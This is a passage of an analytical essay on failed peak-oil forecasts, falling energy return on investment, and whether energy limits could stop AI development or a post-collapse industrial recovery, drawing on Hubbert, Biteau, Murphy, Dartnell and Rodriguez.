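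Deming, who attacks Hubbert's politics as well as his geology, concludes that the single curve had little or no predictive value. This seems too harsh, because the curve predicted the date of a national peak 14 years ahead and the direction of output for almost four decades after it. Its mistake was to assume that the recoverable total is fixed. Although the amount of oil in the ground is fixed for practical purposes, how much is worth extracting depends on the price and on what drillers know how to do.

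A good fit to a bell curve does not prove that geology caused a decline in output. Pennsylvania's production of anthracite, a hard coal, closely followed a symmetrical bell curve, but it declined because demand fell, and the state still has anthracite.

### Duncan and the world peak

In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère used a bell curve to predict that world oil output would peak shortly after 2000. Kenneth Deffeyes, who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, later predicted that the peak would come on Thanksgiving 2005. The Energy Watch Group, a research network based in Germany, said in 2007 that output had peaked in 2006 at 81 million barrels a day. It expected output to fall to 58 million by 2020 and 39 million by 2030.

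World oil output was above 90 million barrels a day in 2020, even though the pandemic had cut demand, and it has since risen to more than 100 million. Analysts differ about which liquids to count as oil, but the differences are far too small to make the forecast correct.

The forecasters were more accurate about conventional oil, the kind that flows to an ordinary well. The International Energy Agency reported in 2010 that conventional crude output had peaked in 2006 at about 70 million barrels a day. Output has stayed at or below roughly that level since. Nearly all the growth in total oil production has come from American shale, Canadian oil sands and the liquids that producers separate from natural gas.

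Richard Duncan, an American engineer, went much further and predicted the collapse of industrial civilisation. He named his Olduvai theory after a gorge in Tanzania where archaeologists have found very early stone tools, because he thought people would return to a Stone Age way of life. World energy production per person had risen until 1979 and then fallen by about a third of a percent a year until 1999. In the version of the theory he published in 2000, Duncan predicted that energy production per person would fall back to its 1930 level, roughly 30% of the peak, by 2030, so industrial civilisation would have lasted a century at most. He expected the steep part of the fall to begin around 2012, with permanent blackouts spreading through the world's electricity networks.

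The decline that Duncan started from was weak evidence for his forecast. The oil shocks of the 1970s and the Soviet collapse had reduced energy use, and population was growing fastest in poor countries, where people use less energy. That growth can lower the world average even if nobody uses less. Energy use per person began to rise again soon after Duncan published, largely because China was burning far more coal, and it is now somewhat higher than in 1979. It would have to fall by more than two thirds in about four years for his forecast to come true.

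### Peak oil and the singularity

In the same years, other people predicted a technological singularity, in which machines become more intelligent than people and then improve themselves so quickly that nobody can foresee the result. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029. If oil had peaked in 2005 and industry was about to shrink, there would not be enough time to develop such machines.

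The Resource Insights blog post *The singularity* (2008) argued from a peak-oil perspective that people were mistaking the effects of cheap energy for the effects of technology. Without that energy, it said, society could never have built the infrastructure or employed enough people to develop so many inventions. It added that oil discoveries were falling and replacements were lagging, so waiting for future machines to solve the problem was a mistake.

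The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful version of the argument in *Our faith in technology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. People who expected the singularity often relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Jones replied that Moore's law is a shared target that chip companies plan their research to meet, not a law of nature, and that they can meet it only while society keeps running. He warned that technology "need not advance at all", and that a collapse caused by resource shortage or climate change would stop it abruptly.

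Jones's conditional claim is hard to dispute. The disagreement was over how likely the collapse was. A reader commented under the essay that biofuels, nuclear power and renewables could replace oil, perhaps with some difficulty, but not enough to bring down society. He also complained that Jones criticised others for extrapolating from charts but accepted simplified worries about peak oil without examining how fast fields were declining or what new recovery methods could do about it.

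Jones thought solar was the only renewable source that could realistically support a large industrial society, but that the panels of the time were too expensive and too hard to make in the quantities needed. He hoped nanotechnology would change this. Instead, manufacturers made ordinary silicon panels cheap by producing them in very large numbers.

By about 2010, people who took both AGI and fuel depletion seriously were comparing the expected dates in online discussions. One guessed that AGI was 30 years away and doubted that society had 30 years left. Someone objected that people had made such predictions for centuries and had nearly always been wrong. The reply was that the earlier failures were irrelevant, because this prediction came from geologists who were measuring the decline of the fuels the world depended on.

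That reply has some merit, because past false alarms about firewood or coal are little evidence of how fast an oilfield is emptying. But the geologists' measurements were mostly of conventional oil. For the prediction to come true, a peak in conventional oil had to lead to a peak in all oil, then to less energy overall, and then to such severe damage to society that research stopped. Only the peak in conventional oil has happened. Others in the same discussions pointed out that even if energy became more expensive, computers might keep improving for long enough to produce AGI.

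In *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* (2026), the podcaster KMO recalls once holding the pessimistic view. He had believed in the singularity since the 1990s. In early 2007 he interviewed Dmitry Orlov, a writer who expected a rapid collapse, and the claim that conventional oil had peaked in 2005 persuaded him. Shortages seemed to be starting, and he could not see industrial research continuing for the two decades before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The 2008 financial crisis seemed to confirm this, and he soon stopped raising the singularity with his guests.

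He now thinks the movement was largely right about conventional oil and "catastrophically wrong about what would follow from its peak". By his figures, oil cost 91 dollars a barrel in 2026, even with the Strait of Hormuz under blockade. That was less than the July 2006 price of 75 dollars, which is about 123 in 2026 money. AGI in the sense used here still does not exist, so which of the two would come first is not formally settled. But companies kept building more capable AI throughout the years when he had expected industry to be collapsing.

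### Why the shortages did not arrive

The forecasters who were wrong generally assumed that demand would grow, or at least hold steady, while supply stayed fixed. But when fuel becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less or switch to something else, while producers return to deposits that were previously unprofitable and have more money to spend on finding better methods. Fracking was an old technique, but it spread to oil during the years of high prices after the mid-2000s, when pessimists had expected production to start declining.

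The world has already extracted more than the 1,250 billion barrels of oil that Hubbert assumed it would ever produce. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, still put the world's proven reserves of crude at about 1,570 billion barrels at the end of 2024. Outsiders can't check many of its members' figures, but even if a third of this oil did not exist, more than 1,000 billion barrels would remain.

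Forecasts of decline have been more accurate for single fields and countries than for the world. Pressure in a field drops as producers empty it, and a country has a limited number of fields. British coal output never recovered from its peak, and North Sea oil output has been declining since about 1999. New methods reversed the decline in United States oil output, but only after 38 years.

### Whether the next substitution will work

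Past substitutions don't guarantee that another substitute will turn up. There have been only a few, and in each the replacement was already there when people needed it. Oil was on sale when Jevons wrote, and geologists knew about the oil in shale long before 2008. People used these resources cleverly, but they were also lucky that the Earth contained them.

Britain and the United States could also buy fuel from abroad when their own output fell. Their experience shows that a country can do well after its own production peaks, but the world as a whole cannot import fuel. Most substitutions so far have replaced one fossil fuel with another. Resource Insights gave the fossil share of the world's energy as 86% in 2008, and the Energy Institute gives the same share for 2025, although their methods may differ slightly. Coal, oil and gas are finite whether or not earlier forecasters misjudged how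 much there was.

A substitute might also come too late. A high price gives people a reason to look for one, but they still have to build it, and if supply fell quickly they might have to do so during a recession. Jevons's readers had decades to adjust, but a society that lost a tenth of its oil every year would not have that long.

If AGI and self-replicating machinery are a few decades away or less, though, coal and oil reserves look large enough to last until then. The main substitute, solar power, no longer depends on a future discovery, since factories already make hundreds of gigawatts of panels a year. Anyone who still expects energy to run short first has to explain why these reserves and solar panels will not be enough. The usual explanation is that getting energy takes energy, and that the amount needed for each unit obtained is rising.

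## The argument that falling energy surplus will end growth first

In 2022 Corentin Biteau wrote a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum about what he called the great energy descent. Many of the forum's readers, who try to work out how to do the most good, assume that growth will continue for centuries and eventually reach space. Biteau instead expected the world's energy supply to start shrinking within a few decades, and put the probability above 85%. He made no original calculations but collected the strongest arguments he could find, many of them from French energy experts.

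His case has five steps:

1. Companies extract the best deposits first, so the fuel that remains is deeper, thinner or further away.
2. EROI therefore falls, and the energy sector uses up a growing share of what it produces. Biteau cites an estimate that obtaining oil now takes 15% of the energy in it, rising to 50% by 2050.
3. The substitutes are worse. People need fossil fuels and scarce metals to build solar panels, wind turbines and reactors, and replacing the whole system would take decades.
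4. High prices can't solve the problem. Once energy spending reaches about 8 to 10% of GDP, a recession follows, and companies cancel the investments that would have raised supply.
5. Economic output depends closely on energy, so growth stops and then reverses.

Biteau concluded that people will almost certainly never settle other solar systems, since this would take centuries of further growth. He was less sure about AI. If AGI was likely within ten years, he thought the descent would change little. If it took longer, financial crises could cut research budgets and break the long supply chains for computer chips. He thought this might be good news because it would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. He did not claim that fuel would run out completely, and he put the probability of all societies suddenly collapsing within the century at only 20%.

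### How much a falling EROI costs

The share of output that remains as net energy is

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Net share | Gross energy needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

When EROI falls from 50 to 10, society loses 8 percentage points of its energy, which it would hardly notice if the loss were spread over a few decades. When EROI falls from 5 to 2, it loses 30 points. The steep part of this curve is known as the net energy cliff, and *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) puts its start at an EROI of about 10 to 15. Biteau's figures for oil are all on the steep part, since EROI is a little under 7 when extraction takes 15% of the energy and 2 when it takes 50%.

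It is hard to say where the world is on this curve because EROI depends on how analysts count the energy that producers use themselves. Suppose an oil company delivers 100 units of fuel, burns another 20 units of its own oil on site, and buys equipment that took 5 units to make. If an analyst counts the 20 units as an investment, the EROI is 100/25, or 4. If the analyst counts them as a loss that never reached the market, it is 100/5, or 20. Society is left with 95 units in both cases. Norway and Cavalié argue for the second method because it measures this surplus, and warn that the choice of method can make a gradual decline look like an imminent crisis.

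This also makes it risky to name a minimum EROI for a modern society. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) says that a high standard of living requires an EROI of more than 20 to 30, and that renewables on Earth cannot provide it. It concludes that people should build solar power in space, whereas the same worry led Biteau to dismiss space settlement.

### Returns where people use the energy

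The first two steps are partly true by definition. According to *What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015), high-grade deposits are the ones with the highest EROI, so using them first lowers the average EROI unless technology improves. We need data to tell how fast this is happening.

Older comparisons often gave fossil fuels an EROI above 25 and renewables much less. But Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019), in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels*, pointed out that the fossil figures describe coal at the mine and oil at the well, before refineries and power stations turn them into usable fuel and electricity. EROI was about 6 for finished fuels and could be as low as 3 for electricity from fossil fuels, according to The Ecologist's *Fossil fuels and energy investment*.

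A car engine turns most of its petrol into waste heat, so *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) also calculates EROI using only useful energy, such as the motion of the car or the warmth of a room. The paper estimates that the EROI of fossil fuels delivered to customers fell slowly, from 9.6 in 1971 to about 8.5 in 2020. Over the same period, the EROI for useful energy rose from 2.9 to about 3.5, because engines and power stations improved faster than the deposits worsened.

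They then calculated the EROI that a source of electricity needs to match fossil fuels. One unit of energy invested in fossil fuels yields 3.5 units of useful energy. The invested unit could itself have provided about 0.4 units of useful energy, so the gain is about 3.1. The paper's results imply that roughly 85% of electricity ends up as useful energy, so a solar or wind farm with an EROI of *E* gains (*E* − 1) × 0.85. This reaches 3.1 when *E* is about 4.6. The median published EROI estimates that Aramendia and colleagues use are 11.4 for solar and 23.6 for wind.

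Because the sun and wind are not always available, Aramendia and colleagues also adjusted these values using official and academic plans for Europe and the United States. In these plans, grids store 7 to 30% of solar and wind output and waste up to 14%. Both sources still stayed well above 4.6. Solar does less well against natural gas alone, where it has to reach 10.6, and in low-temperature heating, where the threshold is 14.3. Heat pumps would lower the threshold, since they deliver several units of heat for each unit of electricity. The published estimates for renewables may leave out some of the energy used by suppliers, but the study also left out the energy used to build oil rigs and refineries, which makes fossil fuels look better than they are.

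This is strong evidence against the claim that substitutes provide too little surplus energy. Biteau later accepted that renewables return enough energy, and said they had improved faster than almost anyone expected. But the calculation describes a finished system and does not show whether there would be enough energy to build it.

### The energy trap

Tom Murphy, a physicist who writes the blog Do the Math, described this problem in *The Energy Trap* (2011). Oil companies use much of their energy as they produce each barrel, but the builder of a solar farm uses nearly all of it before the farm delivers anything. Murphy imagined a world that uses 100 units of fossil energy and loses 2 units of supply every year. Its replacements last 40 years and have an EROI of 10, so they take four years to return the energy used to build them. Replacing the 2 missing units therefore takes 8 units up front.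 A society that builds the replacements has 92 units left for other uses that year, while one that builds none has 98 the following year. Cancelling the program would cause an immediate boom by freeing energy for other uses, which gives politicians a reason to do it.

In a gentler version, construction grows over ten years until it adds 4 units a year. The table shows Murphy's results and the results of the same calculation with a payback time of one year, roughly that of large solar farms today.

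| Year | Energy available if nobody builds | Payback time of 4 years | Payback time of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 94 | 91.6 | 95.2 |
| 5 | 90 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 84 | 85.6 | 95.2 |
| 10 | 80 | 86.0 | 98.0 |
| 12 | 76 | 90.0 | 102.0 |

Society takes ten years to recover the energy it gave up under Murphy's assumed payback time. If the payback time is one year, the builders are never worse off than those who do nothing, so there is no trap. This follows from Murphy's own rule that the trap disappears when EROI equals the lifetime in years, which means a payback time of one year. He assumed three to four years for solar because that was reasonable in 2011.

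Part of the trap remains, because the replacements for fossil fuels take energy to build. Estimates by Aramendia and colleagues imply that solar takes 0.7 to 3.1 years to return that energy and wind takes 0.9 to 1.9, and they warn that useful energy might dip temporarily during the transition. Batteries, power lines and electric trucks take energy to build as well. *A Net Energy-based Analysis for a Climate-constrained Sustainable Energy Transition* (2015) found that investment in renewables would have to rise more than tenfold within three decades, and that waiting too long would leave too little fossil energy to do the building. But the trap applies only when total energy supply is falling, and at present supply is still growing while people build the replacements.

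In *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, Murphy adds that every solar panel and dam so far has depended mostly on fossil energy. He also argues that electricity is poorly suited to industrial heat because a heater hot enough to melt steel would melt too. He overstates the problem with heat, since steelmakers already melt scrap with electric arcs between graphite electrodes, which produces more than a quarter of the world's steel. Making cement, or iron from ore, without fossil fuels is harder and still rare.

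### Oil shocks and the price ceiling

Biteau's fourth step has the best historical support. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Recessions followed both times, and sharp rises in the oil price have preceded most American recessions since the Second World War. World economic growth fell from nearly 5% a year before 1973 to about 3% afterwards. Growth in American output per hour worked fell from almost 3% a year to about half that for the next two decades.

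The economist William Nordhaus found that the American productivity slowdown was worst in energy-intensive industries such as pipelines, electric utilities and air transport, so oil was probably part of the cause. But oil became cheap again in 1986, and productivity growth did not recover until the mid-1990s, when firms were learning to use computers. Central banks also raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation, and economists still disagree about how much of the damage this caused.

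The high prices did bring new supply, but only after the recessions had begun. Companies developed oilfields in Alaska and the North Sea. France built 56 reactors in 15 years and replaced about 30% of its total energy use, by Murphy's estimate. Oil's share of the world's electricity fell from about a quarter to a few percent. Biteau acknowledges much of this, but replies that growth never returned to its earlier rate and that the substitutes were usually more expensive.

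The fourth step would end growth only if each recession destroyed the investment needed to escape the next one. Gail Tverberg predicted something like this in *Why EIA, IEA, and Randers’ 2052 Energy Forecasts are Wrong* (Our Finite World, 2014). She expected a lack of capital to reduce production of all fossil fuels within a few years, but production of coal, oil and gas has risen since then.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was a harder test. It disrupted about a fifth of the world's oil and gas supplies, and the World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* called it the largest oil market shock in history. In June the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expected world growth to slow from 3.4% in 2025 to 2.8% if the disruption was short. If it was prolonged, growth would be 2.1% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027, with some countries in recession, according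 to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran war energy shock could slam global economy into recession, OECD warns* (2026). By late October the disruption had lasted nearly eight months, and the head of the oil company Saudi Aramco was warning of 2% growth and inflation above 6% if it continued, according to Hodges's *Aramco CEO warns of 2% GDP growth, >6% inflation* (2026).

These numbers are bad, but they still show the world economy growing. One reason is that economies now use less oil per unit of output than in the 1970s. Analysts quoted in *Strait of Hormuz closure threatens recession rivaling 2008* (Gindis, 2026) also expected this to limit the economic damage.

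A blockade is an imperfect test of depletion, though. When oil is expensive because ships can't pass, much of the extra money goes to exporters elsewhere, who can spend it. The OECD raised its growth forecast for the United States by 0.3 points while cutting the euro area's by 0.4, as Imsirovic and Fatas note in *Mideast Conflict Provides a Test of Economic Resilience*. If the wells are deeper instead, the extra steel and energy used to reach the oil can't be used for anything else. Depletion would also be permanent, so nobody could get through it by drawing down stocks, but it would probably be far slower than losing a fifth of supply in a few weeks.

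### Whether output needs the energy

Energy use and GDP have risen together for most of modern history, but this could mean that energy makes growth possible, that richer people buy more energy, or both. Biteau relies partly on a 2014 paper by the economists Gaël Giraud and Zeynep Kahraman, who estimated that output depends on energy far more than energy's small share of costs would suggest. If a 10% fall in energy use cuts output by 6%, as their estimates roughly imply, the descent would be a disaster. If the effect is instead proportional to energy's share of costs, and that share is 8%, the same fall cuts output by only 0.8%. Using the cost share works for small changes but underestimates the effect of large ones, because energy takes up a larger share of costs as it becomes scarce.

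Many economists have tried to settle the question with Granger tests, which check whether past changes in energy use help to predict output, or the reverse. Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern reviewed about 70 such studies in 2014. They found no reliable effect in the literature as a whole, after allowing for models with too many variables for their data and for journals' preference for positive results. Among studies that also took energy prices into account, they found a reliable effect of output on energy use. In most of the data, energy was available to anyone who would pay for it, so the tests provide little evidence about what would happen if it were not, and they do not show that an economy could do without energy.

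The link between energy and growth is at least loose enough to allow some growth with less energy. The *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from the ETC, a coalition of energy, industry and finance leaders, reports that world energy supply grew by about 1% in 2025. The OECD put economic growth that year at 3.4%. If that gap held, energy supply would have to shrink by more than 2% a year before growth stopped. One year is weak evidence, and the gap might narrow in a crisis. Biteau is right that the world economy has not yet grown for long while its total energy use fell.

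### Models that end in decline

Biteau gives weight to MEDEAS, a computer model built mainly by researchers at the University of Valladolid. Unlike most models of the energy transition, it includes falling EROI, limited minerals and climate damage. In one scenario, the world moves to fully renewable electricity by 2060, and the EROI of the whole energy system falls from about 12 to 3 by mid-century, then recovers to 5. By the formula above, the net share would drop from 92% to 67% and then rise to 80%.

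The model's results depend heavily on the EROI values that go into it. Aramendia and colleagues repeated their comparison using lower estimates for solar and wind by two of the MEDEAS researchers, and their main result still held. Biteau reports that climate damage makes output in MEDEAS level off and decline even when energy is unlimited, so energy limits don't explain all of the decline the model projects.

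The idea behind such models goes back to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT. In their model, as resources run down, industry has to put a growing share of its capital into extracting them, until it can no longer replace worn-out machines. In the standard run, industrial output per person peaks and collapses in the first half of the twenty-first century.

In 2020 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington compared four of the model's scenarios with recent data. The two closest matches were a scenario with twice the resources, which collapses because of pollution, and one with rapid technical progress, which declines but does not collapse. The standard run, where resource depletion causes the collapse, fitted less well, although many people took her results as confirmation of the collapse.

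The scenarios also differ little before about 2020, so we can't tell from a good fit up to then which one will follow. A reply to the forum question *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* makes this point and also criticizes the comparison for giving education spending the same weight as carbon dioxide. Its most important criticism is that even the high-technology scenario does not let people replace exhausted resources with renewable ones. A model without that option will show growth ending sooner or later, regardless of the data.

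### Metals and uranium

For metals, Biteau relied on Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland, who estimated in 2021 what it would take to replace all fossil fuels. Michaux calculated that the world would need 221,594 new power stations, compared with the 46,423 that existed in 2018, and that one generation of batteries would need more of several metals than current reserves contain. The number of power stations makes the task look harder than it is, because by his count it takes 213 average solar farms to replace one coal plant, and a solar farm is much quicker to build.

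The battery estimate depends mostly on Michaux's assumption that grids would need about four weeks of backup, nearly all of it in lithium-ion batteries. Critics replied that nobody plans to build such a system, because batteries are suited to storing power for hours. They said hydropower, spare capacity, long-distance lines or stored fuels can cover longer gaps more cheaply. They also objected to treating reserves as a fixed limit. The 2016 paper on space development quoted an estimate of 28 years to mine enough lithium for a renewable system. Lithium mining has grown about sixfold since, which would cut this to roughly five years. New mines still take a long time to open, so a shortage of mined metal could slow construction even if there is plenty in the ground.

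If today's nuclear reactors replaced all fossil fuels, the identified uranium would last only about eight years instead of 130. Breeder reactors would extend those eight years to more than seven centuries and make much poorer ore worth mining.

A physicist commenting on Murphy's energy trap post used gold mining to estimate roughly how much energy it would take to mine nuclear fuel from ordinary rock. Miners extract gold from ore that contains about one part per million, and use about 143 gigajoules per kilogram. Uranium and thorium are around ten times as concentrated in ordinary rock as gold is in that ore, and a kilogram releases about 83,000 gigajoules in a breeder reactor, nearly 600 times the energy used to mine a kilogram of gold. Murphy answered that the trap comes from the energy it takes to build the reactor, and mining does not change that. Only a handful of breeders are running,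 so they are no help in the near term.

### The premise that carries the conclusion

Suppose that people extract the best deposits first, fossil EROI keeps falling, and output depends heavily on energy. Growth can still continue if people build replacements faster than fossil supply declines. If they can't, there will be a long recession even if solar panels have an excellent EROI. Biteau's conclusion therefore depends mainly on the claim that replacement will be too slow.

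Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in electricity generation in 2025, according to the ETC. That growth was about 3 EJ, while fossil fuels supply a little over 500 EJ a year. If demand stayed flat, adding renewables at this rate could offset a fall in fossil supply of about 0.6% a year, or about 1.5% where each unit of electricity replaces two and a half units of fuel, as when a solar farm displaces a coal plant.

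Those rates are too low to offset Murphy's 2% decline, but they are rising quickly as solar power grows. People also bought 21 million electric vehicles in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, according to the LSE. Batteries increasingly store midday solar power for the evening. Nuclear construction is much slower. The reactors under construction worldwide total roughly 70 gigawatts and would generate about 500 terawatt-hours a year, less than solar added in 2025.

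So far the new supply has mostly met new demand. Clean electricity covered only about 40% of the growth in energy use in 2025, and fossil fuels supplied the rest. Burning more fossil fuels is a serious problem for the climate, but it is not an energy descent, because total energy use was still growing.

A fast decline would most likely need a collapse in investment. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that world oil output would fall by about 8% a year if companies stopped investing in oilfields altogether. Renewables could not replace that much energy in time, so a financial crisis that stopped drilling for years would do what Biteau fears. It would also have to stop people from building solar farms, and neither the 1970s nor 2026 has produced anything close to this. In March 2026, early in the oil shock, the OECD was still citing strong investment in technology as a reason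 to expect steady growth, according to ABC News' *Could the standoff in the Strait of Hormuz trigger a global recession?*

Biteau's view has moved in this direction. In a later comment he worried less about 2050 and more about the disruption before then, because trucks, steelworks, cement kilns and fertilizer plants still run on fossil fuels and will take a long time to convert. This is a reasonable concern about how fast people can build, but it gives little reason to think that a shrinking energy surplus will stop advanced machines from being developed in the next decade or two.

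## Rebuilding industry without easy coal and oil

A society with working mines, dams and factories can replace its fuels gradually. People who had lost all of these in a nuclear war or a pandemic would have a harder task, because earlier generations would already have burned the most accessible coal and oil. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that they could not do it at all. He thought each planet gets "one chance, and one chance only", because no species, however capable, can climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology once the coal, oil and rich metal ores are gone.

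If Hoyle was right, depletion could rule out AGI and self-replicating machinery permanently, but only if society collapses before anyone builds them.

### Why heat is harder to replace than electricity

Lewis Dartnell gave a more hopeful answer in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), an essay for the online magazine Aeon. Dartnell, an astrobiologist, had recently written a book on how survivors could rebuild technology from scratch. In the essay, he asked what they could do with no accessible coal or oil, and concluded "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

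Electricity is the easier part. A water wheel or windmill can generate it by spinning a magnet inside a coil of wire. Dartnell imagined a society that moves on from these to hydroelectric dams and relies on electric trains and trams for transport, mostly without combustion engines.

But industry also needs heat. Limestone turns into lime at about 900°C, and glass and cement need around 1,450°C or more. Making iron also requires carbon, because the ore is iron combined with oxygen. In a blast furnace, burning carbon produces carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can produce high temperatures in a small spot, but they work poorly in cloudy places and can't easily heat the inside of a blast furnace. Dartnell therefore thought survivors would have to burn something.

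Even people who found coal would have to bake it into coke before using it to smelt iron. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a historian's blog series on how people made iron, explains that raw coal often contains sulphur, which spoils the iron. Dung does not burn hot enough to smelt iron, and peat seems to have the same problem. Charcoal works, and people made iron with it for thousands of years before they used coke.

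### How much forest iron would need

Charcoal is what remains, mostly carbon, when wood bakes with little air. Brazil still uses it to make several million tonnes of iron a year, mainly from fast-growing eucalyptus. The forest area that a charcoal iron industry needs is

area = iron per year × charcoal per tonne of iron × wood per tonne of charcoal ÷ wood grown per hectare per year

The table gives the result for a million tonnes of iron a year, using round figures for dry wood.

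| Method | Charcoal per tonne of iron | Wood per tonne of charcoal | Wood per hectare per year | Forest needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteenth-century furnace, English woodland | 2 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 20,000 km² |
| Modern furnace, English woodland | 0.7 tonnes | 3.5 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 4,900 km² |
| Modern furnace, Brazilian eucalyptus | 0.7 tonnes | 3.5 tonnes | 18 tonnes | 1,400 km² |

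Britain made roughly 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850. Making that much with charcoal by the old methods would have required woodland covering a third of England. Better furnaces and kilns would have reduced this to less than a tenth of England, with the same soil and trees. Knowing how to build them saves more land than growing the wood in Brazil, where trees grow faster.

Wood yields are uncertain. Dartnell estimates that a hectare of coppice (woodland that regrows from its stumps after each harvest) is equivalent to 5 to 10 tonnes of coal a year, two to four times Wrigley's rule of one ton per acre. Willow and other fast-growing plants might yield even more.

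Brazil is good evidence that charcoal can support a large iron industry, but it does not show that survivors could start one quickly. Its plantations use fertiliser and diesel trucks, and for decades much of the charcoal came from clearing native forest. Charcoal also crumbles under weight, so charcoal furnaces must be smaller than coke furnaces. At Brazilian yields, making the world's current iron output of about 1.3 billion tonnes a year with charcoal would take 1.8 million square kilometres of plantation, nearly the area of Mexico. A recovering society could manage for a long time with a thousandth of that output.

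### From scrap metal to hydroelectric dams

For the first few centuries, survivors might hardly need to smelt ore, because they could reuse existing steel. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of it, about 13,000 times Britain's iron output in 1850. Iron is not destroyed by use, as coal is, although Hoyle counted the loss of rich ores as part of the problem. Dartnell said in a 2022 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that even badly corroded metal is a very rich ore, and that people could smelt the remains of a skyscraper a thousand years later.

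People can make many of the tools for shaping metal with simple means. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Precise screws are harder to make. The first accurate metal ones took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. Survivors could save a great deal of time by taking a single long screw from a museum or factory and using it to cut more.

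Water and wind would provide the first mechanical power. According to Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on population history, people for most of history built the equipment from wood and other plant materials, and it worked only in certain places. Survivors could add generators. Researchers who fitted one to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or nearly 6 kilowatts on average. That is enough to run three kettles continuously, or to melt about 110 tonnes of scrap steel a year in an electric arc furnace.

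With hydroelectric dams, a rebuilding society could melt scrap on an industrial scale. Melting a million tonnes a year takes about 50 megawatts on average, which a modest hydroelectric plant can supply. Electricity can also reduce the wood needed to make new iron. In the 1910s, Swedish ironworks ran electric furnaces that heated the ore with hydropower and used charcoal mainly to remove the oxygen, which cut their charcoal use by roughly half. From 1905, a Norwegian company used hydropower to make nitrogen fertiliser from air. Dartnell therefore exaggerated how much industrial heat has to come from burning, but these examples support his view that industry without fossil fuels would be most likely to begin in parts of Scandinavia or Canada, where there are fast rivers for electricity and large forests for heat.

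Solar panels would come late because they need extremely pure silicon, which Dartnell doubts a society could make unless it already had a lot of energy and advanced industry. Surviving panels would help for a while, but Dartnell says they lose about 1% of their output each year. At that rate, they would lose about half their output after 70 years.

Land could again limit the energy supply. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave farmland empty, and forests would grow back over it within a decade or two. As the population recovered, growing more fuel would leave less land for food, as it did in Elizabethan England. People would avoid this shortage only if they built enough dams or found another energy source before wood became expensive.

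People rebuilding industry would also need to know what to build. Dartnell doubts that anyone without cheap coal would have the chance to test engines as wasteful as Newcomen's. People with drawings of an efficient turbine could skip those engines. His route to rebuilding industry depends much more on this knowledge than on leftover equipment. He says it assumes people can build efficient steam turbines and engines, and he is unsure whether their descendants could work out the designs again.

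### How long recovery might take

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied the collapse of civilisation, tried to quantify recovery from a collapse so severe that people go back to hunting and gathering. She wrote a draft in 2019 and 2020 under Dartnell's supervision. When she made it public more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

She expected farming to return within years if the climate allowed it, because people in several regions had invented it independently after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, roughly 10,000 years after farming. She treated its arrival as a random event that is equally likely in any year, so that

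chance of industry within *t* years = 1 − exp(−*t* ÷ *m*)

where *m* is the average wait and exp is the exponential function. An average wait of 10,000 years gives a 90% range of about 500 to 30,000 years. Rodriguez describes this as the case in which half of all re-run histories would have had an industrial revolution by now. It is actually 63%, and for half the average wait would have to be about 14,000 years. In her pessimistic case, only 10% of histories would have industrialised by now, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

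She then estimated how much faster or slower things would go the second time.

| Factor | Multiplies the speed of recovery by |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover physical goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge in books and artefacts | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All together | about 3 to 90 |

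Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic case gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Institutions and values account for most of the speed-up in Rodriguez's estimate, and she calls her view of them very speculative. Without their row, her best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The missing coal and oil, which are part of the first row, matter much less. At worst they double the recovery time, and she thinks leftover goods would more than make up for them.

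A slow recovery could also outlast the surviving books. Rodriguez reasons that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and that books there could last for centuries. They would help if recovery takes 300 years, but if it takes 3,000, people have to keep copying the books and understanding them, and small groups tend to lose skills. Europeans lost the Roman method of making concrete for well over a thousand years, even though the Pantheon, which was built with it, was still standing.

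Rodriguez estimated the chance that people recover at all by comparing these recovery times with the risk that a natural disaster wipes them out first. If that risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, a figure based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of recovery is 97 to 99.99%. If the risk is 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance falls to as little as 32% in the pessimistic case.

This calculation can't refute Hoyle because it assumes that industry always returns if people survive long enough, which he denied. Rodriguez rejects his view for separate reasons: there is still plenty of coal, and charcoal, water and wind could supply much of the rest. She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

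### How much surface coal is left

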